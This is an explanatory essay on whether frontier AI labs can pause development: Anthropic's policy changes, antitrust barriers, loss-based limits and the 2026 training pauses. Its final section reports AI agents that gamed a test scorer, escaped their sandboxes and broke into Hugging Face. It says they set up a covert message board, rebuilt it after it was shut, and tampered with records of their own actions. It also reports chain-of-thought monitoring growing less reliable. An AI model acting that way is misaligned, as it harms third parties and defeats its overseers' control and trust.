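Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic published version 3.0, which omitted the pledge to halt. The new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The most demanding safeguards are now recommendations, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

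The company's own commitments mostly concern disclosure. It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding goals, and promises to grade itself against them publicly. It also publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models every three to six months. Outside experts must review the report if it has significant redactions and covers a "highly capable" model. This means a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

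Anthropic still promises, in an appendix, to delay in two cases, both of which depend on its competitors. First, if it has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it can do the same. It has promised no delay when a close rival is less careful, which is the situation described in the standard reply to unilateral restraint.

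Some of the later changes added checks. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose the danger anyway, both its board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. Since April 2026 the Trust can also request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers. That month the company also clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, which had always been true, but it had given up its obligation to do so.

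### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in the post that accompanied the new policy. The first was that thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial could not settle the matter either, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it finished. The second was that governments had begun to prioritise competitiveness and growth, and had not responded to the warning signs as Anthropic had hoped. The third was that the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that a security standard meant to stop the most capable states was not currently achievable.

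Anthropic also argued in the policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies would determine how fast the field moved, and the careful ones could no longer carry out safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen", and repeated this in the July 2026 version. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that one company executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

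Ambiguity about whether a model has crossed a threshold is the weakest of these reasons for dropping the pledge. The 2024 version already dealt with it by requiring Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show otherwise. Uncertain tests therefore made the pledge harder to keep, but not meaningless. The political climate is a stronger reason, because Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, and a halt achieves less if nobody responds.

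The strongest of Anthropic's three reasons for withdrawing the pledge is that no company may be able to meet some of the required safeguards alone. If so, promising to wait for them means stopping indefinitely. Anthropic could have kept the pledge on paper by writing easy standards for the higher levels, but it said it rejected this because it would defeat the policy's purpose. Withdrawing the pledge openly was more honest. But if a company thinks a model needs protection that nobody can yet provide, it also has a reason not to build the model, and Anthropic's three reasons don't address this objection.

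### "When AI builds itself"

Anthropic set out its position on pausing again in June 2026, this time with evidence that the need for a pause was growing. In *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the in-house Anthropic Institute described how far Claude had taken over the company's research.

In one test, Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These speedups depend on how inefficient the starting code is, so they allow a fair comparison between models but do not mean that real training became 52 times faster.

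In a harder test, Claude agents worked on an open problem in alignment, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, though people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

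Choosing what to work on remained the main human advantage, and the evidence that Claude is catching up there is weaker. Favaro and Clark took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off course and asked Claude what to do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, judged the answers. It preferred Claude's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. But at 127 other moments, where the researcher's choice had been strong, it preferred Claude's only about 20% of the time.

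Favaro and Clark argued that progress would compound even if Claude never learned to choose problems well, because each researcher could direct far more work. They thought the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development so that alignment research and social institutions could keep up. They said a pause would require several well-resourced labs, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. It would also need rules for what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. They cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that countries can verify such agreements, but added that verification systems took decades to build and that the world does not have that long.

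Anthropic's offer to join a verified pause commits it to little for now, because the company says the means of verification do not exist. The Anthropic Institute did promise to research verification and to bring policymakers and other labs together. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reported that Anthropic also planned to take the subject to lawmakers in the following months.

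Some readers saw self-interest in the essay. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick said it contained "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs", and the analyst Michael Spencer noted that the latest very large early funding rounds had gone to start-ups working on self-improving AI. A company that says its product can almost do research is advertising the product as well as warning about it, which is a reason to want outside measurements. METR's assessment in November supports the essay's general claim.

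The essay gives much less support for its claim that a lone pause would merely change the front-runner than for its claim that research is speeding up. Favaro and Clark gave no estimate of how far ahead Anthropic was, which lab would take over, or how much less careful that lab would be. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's exit can raise or lower the risk, depending on such gaps between labs. In Gan's model, one lab nearly stopping lowers the risk, mostly by removing that lab's own contribution. The essay's evidence also gives a reason to think a pause would change more than the order of the labs. If the best models speed up research this much, a lab that stops building better ones also stops accelerating its own research, and the new leader may be working with weaker tools.

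### A promise that failed, or a lesson learned

Critics read this history as proof that voluntary promises fail under competition just when they start to constrain a company. Andrew Strait, of the Ada Lovelace Institute, had warned in Perrigo's 2024 article that such policies "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive". After the withdrawal, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any lab's safety commitments worthless. Heidy Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, argued in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic had always neglected the ordinary harms of current AI and was now dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself.

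The timing fits this reading. Anthropic withdrew the pledge two weeks after announcing that it could barely rule out its next threshold, and it wrote that it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels. Firstpost reported that Anthropic told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of regulation. But the pledge never required Anthropic to halt, so nobody knows whether it would have done so. The ASL-3 safeguards show that it would accept some burdens to keep its word. Critics can say that Anthropic withdrew the promise when it expected to be constrained by it, which is nearly as bad as breaking it for anyone who was relying on it.

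Anthropic's defenders can answer that the company learned that a lone halt would not reduce the total risk. Anthropic still promises to delay when it has a clear lead, which is the case where stopping alone helps. This is good evidence for the defenders' view, because a company that merely wanted to be free of restraint would have dropped that promise too. The 2024 footnote also shows that Anthropic had doubts about acting alone more than a year before the withdrawal.

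It is hard to say what Anthropic learned, and when. Its clearest experience of a rival ignoring its restraint was the release of ChatGPT, which came before the pledge. The argument that careful labs would only fall behind was also familiar by then, since Scott Alexander's version was the first objection Grace answered in 2022. Anthropic had considered a form of this argument in 2023 and decided that rivals' dangerous models were no excuse. Most of what changed between 2023 and 2026 made the pledge harder to keep, because tests were less conclusive, safeguards were harder and governments were less helpful. Of these changes, only the reduced help from governments bears on whether a halt would reduce risk. No frontier lab had tried halting alone under such a policy, so Anthropic had no result to learn from.

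The record therefore fits the critics' reading better, except that Anthropic withdrew the promise before it was tested. Both readings could be true, since competition can lead a company to accept an argument that is also correct. Better evidence could show how much competition and the argument each contributed to the withdrawal. In 2023 Anthropic promised to forecast each new model's capabilities before training it. If its forecasts from the winter of 2025–26 showed that the next model would need safeguards the company could not build, the critics would have a much stronger case. The evidence would favour the defenders if Anthropic had made an internal estimate in the same months of what rivals would do during a halt, with figures for the rivals' lead and precautions, especially if that estimate could have come out the other way.

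Anthropic's later conduct is also evidence. If stopping alone is useless only when careless rivals are close behind, the company should delay when it has a clear lead, even if it loses a lot by doing so. Its delays in autumn 2026 give a first indication of whether it will. Anthropic could also turn its offer of a joint pause into a contract that outsiders could enforce in court. If the offer is sincere, the company would give up little by signing, because it would have to stop only after its rivals had verifiably stopped too.

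## The call for a coordinated slowdown, and the legal obstacles to one

In July 2026, a month after Anthropic offered to join a verified pause, employees of rival labs jointly asked the US government to help make one possible by supporting "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). They wrote that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone can understand or control.

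The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network had talked to many of them and found that they wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support, but did not want a pause.

The statement appeared on 28 July. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) gives a July count of 1,134 signatories. The number passed 1,200 by the day after publication and reached 1,386 by mid-September. The signatories include four people with a large say in what their companies train next: Amodei; Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI; and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence.

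The signatories cited competitive pressure on both countries and companies. That pressure may explain why labs do not stop alone, but it does not show that stopping alone would be useless. Experts who spoke to Nolan went further than the signatories and repeated the standard reply.

Some signatories went further than the request. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in "a deadly race" and had to coordinate to slow it down. Sutskever supported the request but warned that a badly implemented scheme could make things worse.

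Others doubted the labs' motives. In *Pacing The Frontier*, a TechRadar article by Benedict Collins that shares the statement's title, John Strand, who owns a computer security firm, said he had leaned towards thinking calls for a slowdown "purely performative". By mid-September he thought their sincerity hardly mattered, because neither the United States nor China meant to slow down. The signatures are weak evidence that the labs would accept a slowdown, since asking a government to develop tools requires almost nothing of a company. Signing did carry some legal risk, however, because the statement appeared in an antitrust complaint seven weeks later.

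### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements between businesses "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, condemning them without considering their justification. Agreements between competitors to limit output normally fall into this group, because companies that jointly hold back supply can usually raise prices. A court would see a pact between Anthropic and OpenAI not to train or release better models in much the same way.

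*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that safety might not be an adequate defence even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers once banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy" of the Sherman Act, since Congress had already decided that competition produces better results. The labs would similarly be arguing that competition is too dangerous in their industry.

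A court might be more lenient with AI. Felstead's longer paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that judges sometimes decline to apply the per se rule to arrangements they have little experience with, or in industries where the product requires cooperation, such as college sports. Felstead also thinks it could matter that the risks of AI are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who buy nothing from the labs. But a company's lawyers have to consider that losing an antitrust case can mean paying three times the damage, and that private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can sue even when the federal government prefers not to.

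A lab's risk depends on how the pause is designed. Felstead examined a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and other developers stop work on similar models until they meet agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett described four ways to set this up.

| Design | What the labs commit to | Antitrust risk |
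|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing. Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because the labs have no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract to commission tests, report failures to each other and stop | High, because a court could find it illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, who tells every lab when to stop | Intermediate, because one lab's failed test still limits another's output |
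| Legal requirement | Nothing to each other. A law or regulation tells them when to stop | None, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

The features that would make a pause effective also make it legally dangerous. Labs can trust a pause more if it includes firm commitments, a duty to report, verification and penalties for cheating. But each of these is also evidence of an agreement between competitors and of its terms.

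Much other safety cooperation is probably lawful. Felstead thinks labs could test each other's models, share accident reports and jointly build models for safety evaluation without serious antitrust trouble, and that most such projects would survive the rule of reason. OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models in 2025. The antitrust risk grows if labs exchange commercially sensitive information, such as planned release dates or prices, which could help them coordinate without a formal agreement.

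Legal uncertainty may still deter labs from lawful projects. Until 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and in 2026 they opened an inquiry into the subject. Felstead wants new guidelines to say when a court could judge a pause under the rule of reason. A statute requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds would be the cleanest solution, but Felstead considers it the least likely in the near term.

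### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They hope to represent paying subscribers nationwide. The plaintiffs allege that the companies coordinated largely on 12 September, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Amodei published his essay on pacing that day, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with it. The plaintiffs say the coordination began to take shape with the July statement. They argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions worth less.

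The July statement is poor evidence of a conspiracy. Its signatories asked the government for tools and said that competition was stopping companies from slowing down, which is nearly the opposite of announcing a deal. Even the plaintiffs say they do not object to companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. The exchange of 12 September is better evidence, because the heads of competing companies endorsed slower development within hours of each other, though endorsing an essay is much less than agreeing to withhold a product.

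The plaintiffs object to companies replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint". Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI could kill everyone if "private self-serving agreements" controlled its safety. The plaintiffs do not object to a company deciding by itself to slow down for safety, so the lawsuit does not excuse a lab that fails to do so.

Amodei had foreseen the legal problem in the September essay, where he asked the US government to mediate discussions between labs, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin work. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, had told a Senate hearing there was "no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies from antitrust law. A waiver for conversations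 would let labs discuss tests and dangers more freely, but they would need much broader protection to agree on limits to what they build.

### When a public signal begins to look like an agreement

A lab that stops alone needs no waiver, since Section 1 applies only to agreements. But a lab usually wants its restraint to influence others. Felstead's longer paper notes that courts do not treat companies in a concentrated market as conspiring when they merely watch each other and adjust, citing the Supreme Court's 2007 decision in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*. If Anthropic delays a model because its security is inadequate, and OpenAI sees this and delays one too, each has made its own decision.

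The legal risk grows when a lab addresses its rivals directly. Suppose a lab announces that it will pause for two months and extend the pause only if its competitors also stop. If a competitor accepts and both halt, a plaintiff can describe the exchange as an offer and an acceptance, even though it took place in public. OpenAI's founding charter contains a similar ambiguity. The company promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but assisting the project would presumably require the other developer's consent, so Felstead thinks that carrying out the promise could raise antitrust issues.

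A pause therefore carries more legal risk the more it encourages rivals to join. An unconditional stop for a lab's own reasons is the safest. A conditional pause gives competitors a clearer reason to join, but is easier to portray as one side of an agreement. A lab can reduce the risk by publishing its own safety reasons and criteria for resuming, and by avoiding private talks about timing. It would lose some influence over rivals, but one that fears the same danger could still follow.

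### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On 22 November, OpenAI's Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for a shared measure of progress. Labs would commit not to cross limits based on this and other measurements until people were better at understanding and monitoring AI. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea eight days later in *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and for labs to prove their safeguards adequate before passing each threshold. They argued that shared rules would keep cautious labs from falling behind.

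Pachocki's measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or piece of a word. Suppose the model gave the actual next three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, whose cube root is 1/4, and perplexity is the inverse of that, or 4. The model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice between four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each of the three tokens a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

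Labs usually work with the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss. In the example, loss falls from 1.39 to 0.69. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), OpenAI measures loss on its internal source code, where GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99. If that score is a natural logarithm per token, the perplexity is about 2.7.

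Pachocki favours perplexity because most of a model's ability comes from learning to predict an enormous body of data, and later methods mostly build on that ability. Lorica (2026) noted in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has remained informative while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Limiting loss also has an advantage over limiting computing power, because better training methods can make a model more capable without using more chips.

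Pachocki acknowledged that loss is hard to compare across labs, does not correspond to particular dangers, and does not reflect progress made after pretraining. Pachocki also acknowledged that nobody knows how low loss can go. Publishing the figures gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but Pachocki thought this was worth it for the sake of shared safety measures.

### Kaplan's reply

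Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December and offered to work on shared measures. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The main one is that it does not account for reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage that follows pretraining.

OpenAI's models show why a cap on loss would not reliably limit capability. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit of 0.89 would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure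 of Intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A cap at GPT-4's level would have let through most of the company's progress in that time, though it would have more effect now because OpenAI's loss has been falling quickly since GPT-5.3.

Kaplan also worries that labs could respond to a cap by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, or by finding better training methods to use once the cap rises. Kaplan would instead combine a capability score for finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors embedded in each lab would check the figures.

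A loss limit could still be useful, though these objections show that it is incomplete. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates its effect using open-weight models. Among models with the same perplexity, capability still rose about 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If this holds for the leading labs, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. It may not hold, because labs under a limit would have more reason to look for other ways to improve their models.

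Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, found further problems with the idea but still supported it. A lab could cheat by training a model never to produce the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its perplexity would be infinite however capable it was. Auditors would notice such a crude trick, but subtler ones may exist. Larsen and colleagues also expected labs to accumulate unused training methods under a cap. Those methods could cause a sudden jump in capabilities when the cap ended, or leak to a less careful developer. They thought the delay would probably justify these risks if a reasonable third party judged compliance, though Pachocki had not named one.

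Altman and Brockman also did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocked Altman for worrying about a pace that his own company helps to set. OpenAI could answer much of this criticism by adopting a numerical limit itself and naming an outsider to judge whether it complies.

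The proposal also raises antitrust problems. A contract between labs not to train models below a certain loss would resemble the pausing agreement that Felstead considers most exposed. Kaplan described Pachocki's idea as one that labs could adopt individually, which is legally safer. But if several competitors adopted the same limit after discussing it, plaintiffs would have stronger evidence than the endorsements of 12 September.

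### The White House Accord and China's response

Trump initially rejected the calls for a slowdown. In mid-September he said that the United States was ahead of China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way. On 29 September, however, he and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments.

Altman presented OpenAI's perplexity proposal as a way to advance the Accord, under which labs had agreed to develop safety standards and best practices. But an agreement to develop standards does not oblige a lab to slow down. Voluntary commitments also would not give labs the legal protection of a binding requirement, even with the president's support.

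Amodei had written in the September essay that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. China's government called the appeals for a slowdown "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that confrontation and malicious competition would only disrupt the global governance of AI. Because the government was responding to an argument that cast China as the threat, its reaction is weak evidence of how it would answer an offer of equal limits that both sides could verify. But the reaction does show how hard it is to ask a rival to join a slowdown while telling the public at home that the rival must not win.

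### Whether a lab can wait

By early December, the labs had some of what a coordinated slowdown would need. OpenAI and Anthropic had published their loss curves, and labs had agreed under the Accord to develop safety standards. But they still had no common limit, no measure they could compare directly and no judge with power over all of them. They also lacked a penalty for cheating, clear legal permission and any commitment from China.

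Some of this is a good reason to wait before relying on a joint pause, but a much weaker reason for a lab to do nothing in the meantime. A lab can adopt the milder kinds of restraint without anyone else's agreement, and neither the July statement nor antitrust law prevents it from doing so. Felstead wrote that a single lab's pause would accomplish little, but relied mainly on Anthropic's June essay, which gave no estimate of what rivals would do. The excuse for waiting is therefore only as strong as the standard reply, and in Gan's model a lone slowdown reduces the danger even when rivals carry on as before.

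The best argument for waiting for a coordinated slowdown is that a lab has more bargaining power while it is at the frontier. It can offer its rivals something in return for their restraint. A lab that stopped a year ago has little left to offer, and governments may listen to it less. This is a reason to avoid a stop long enough to remove the lab from the frontier, but it does not justify refusing a delay of a few weeks, or one shorter than the lab's lead over its rivals.

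A lab that says it can't slow down because labs aren't coordinating should also do what it can to bring coordination about. It could publish the capability level at which it will stop even if other labs don't, the evidence it would need to resume, and the name of an outsider who will judge that evidence. None of this requires an antitrust waiver, and other labs and legislators could adopt the same rules later.

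## The training pauses after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their training in the summer of 2026, while asking governments to make a joint slowdown possible. The halts were short, but they are the closest thing so far to an experiment in a lab stopping alone.

### The break-in

In July, while OpenAI was testing several models' hacking ability with the usual safeguards reduced, AI agents escaped the isolated computers meant to contain them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and then into Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model the company never planned to release. Keeping finished models off the market, the mildest kind of restraint, would therefore not have prevented the attack.

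The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, some of which may have had no solution. Agents that were supposed to work separately set up a shared message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there came from those 198. Most of the agents had already obtained the answers by cheating but wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would reject those answers, so they kept attacking without raising their scores.

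Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' behaviour and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common motive in the agents' written reasoning was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents also tried to tamper with records of their own actions, but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

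The investigators found that the agents were trying to get a high score, and found no sign of a longer-term scheme. That motive is less frightening than a desire for power, but it still led to a serious attack on another company. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI did not cover the company's safeguards or planned repairs, so their report cannot show whether the pauses that followed fixed the problem.

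OpenAI had already tried and failed to fix the problem once. One of its teams noticed agents using the message board and the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not know how much that mattered. They closed the gaps they had found and restarted work. Two days later, the agents rebuilt the board using a completely different method, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

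Anthropic's incidents were milder, and none required a model to break out of its test environment. On 30 July the company reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests, because an outside tester's environment was connected to the internet by mistake. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online in a test where it was meant to have internet access.

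### What stopped, and for how long

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Anthropic disclosed its own on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and OpenAI paused again in September.

| Pause | What stopped | What continued | What changed before work resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two weeks after the break-in | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Other research and customer products | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring and simulated attacks on research systems |
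| OpenAI, from 7 August | Training and tests of a new model, Astra, that fell short of stricter security rules | Astra work that met the rules | OpenAI moved the work to more secure systems, one workload at a time |
| OpenAI, until 28 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | New safety and security requirements for the run |
| Anthropic, several weeks up to late August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models, outside hacking tests and, briefly, in-house ones | Lower-risk reinforcement learning | A filter that blocks escape attempts, and rules for outside testers |
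| OpenAI, announced 25 September, ended 1 October | Training and internal use of the most advanced models | Work on less advanced models | No internet access during training, and repairs after OpenAI's own agents tried to break out |

OpenAI did not give exact dates for the two-week pause, but Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, placed it in July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that it was the first time the company had paused any development over safety. Neither lab said it had stopped pretraining. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive the most serious kind of alert are expected to stop the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

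The hold on Astra had a separate cause. On 7 August OpenAI determined that the model might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, calls this level "Critical" and requires stronger safeguards during development. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached this level and said its safeguards were good enough for release. The company launched the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra and restricted its most advanced hacking abilities to selected users.

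OpenAI had some evidence that Astra was safer than the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It built tests from the hardest tasks in the July evaluation and added forbidden targets that a cheating model might attack. Sol went after them in 56% of tests when it ran without production safeguards, and Astra never did. But OpenAI designed the tests around a failure it already understood, so Astra's score is weaker evidence about other kinds of failure.

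On 28 August, before Astra was on sale, OpenAI restarted the large training run it had been holding back. It later told reporters that on the same day it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. These are probably the same run, since OpenAI had said the runs it was holding back were for future versions of Astra. If so, the August pause only delayed the more powerful model.

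Accounts of what caused the September pause differ. OpenAI announced it hours after disclosing that its agents had taken unrequested actions on US government websites over the summer. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company said in October it had paused after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access in September. The September incident is the more likely cause because it was new and concerned training.

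That pause very probably covered the model OpenAI had begun training on 28 August. Neither Condon nor Reuters named the models involved, but Reuters described them as the company's most capable. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that OpenAI had also suspended internal use of its most advanced systems. A model significantly more powerful than Astra would belong to that group. If the model was still in training when the pause began, OpenAI had trained it for about four weeks by then and resumed on 1 October.

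### "An Alien Mind"

On 6 September, between the two pauses, OpenAI published the essay *An Alien Mind* (2026), in which its chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue responsibly scaling "at maximum speed for much longer".

The essay describes weaknesses in both of the main ways to align a model. A lab can reward good conduct during reinforcement learning, but the model may behave differently in situations that training did not cover. The lab can also shape the model's character earlier, through the text the model learns from, but later training on very hard goals can teach the model to compromise its principles to achieve those goals. Pachocki thought the recent hacking incidents involving another company's model were probably an example of this.

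OpenAI monitors its models mainly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out while working on a problem. Pachocki reported that this was becoming less reliable, partly because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down.

Pachocki's strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was that people will need them to defend against other AI systems. Pachocki also argued that progress in alignment has usually accompanied progress in capability. But Pachocki's essay also says that the best models already available could greatly improve the security of critical systems, and that there is little time to use them this way. A lab could pause its next training run and use the computing power for that work. The need for defence is a better reason to keep training if rivals will soon have models that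 today's models cannot defend against.

In the essay, Pachocki committed OpenAI to holding back further scaling on its own "as needed", and expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. Pachocki leads research at OpenAI, which makes this a notable endorsement of unilateral restraint. But "much longer" gives no date, and Pachocki gave no measurement that would show when OpenAI had to slow down. Pachocki also repeated the competitive argument against slowing down, writing that OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier.

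### How rivals responded

On 14 August, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But two and a half weeks later, it revealed that it had also paused some training. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, wrote that some people in the industry credited both pauses to the July statement by lab employees.

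Anthropic was probably not copying OpenAI's announcement. Its pause had lasted several weeks by 31 August, so it must have begun before OpenAI announced its own on 18 August. Anthropic also had its own incidents to deal with. The clearest effect one lab had on the other came from OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in, which Anthropic has said prompted the investigation in which it found its own three cases.

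Anthropic was probably already pausing some training when it said in August that no pause was required. This isn't a contradiction, because the statement was about whole models and the pause covered only some of their training. But the episode shows how little outsiders can see. If the race is a stag hunt, in which a lab has reason to slow down when others do, then a pause that other labs don't know about gives them no reason to slow down.

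OpenAI's second pause did not prompt a matching pause at another lab. Anthropic was carrying out safety reviews during that pause, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents* (Kanchwala, 2026). Anthropic's six-week delay came later in the autumn. In early September, Nolan counted Anthropic as only the second lab to reveal a training pause, so neither Google nor xAI had revealed one by then, although their leaders endorsed slower development later that month.

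There is little sign that anyone gained much from the pauses. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 at about the time it disclosed its pause, as *Anthropic has some alignment problems* noted, and shortly before OpenAI released a new model. Customers are unlikely to change suppliers over a few days' difference. But the pauses are a poor test of the standard reply that a careless rival will overtake a careful lab that stops, because the two leading labs were both partly stopped in August, and OpenAI's pause in September may have lasted less than a week.

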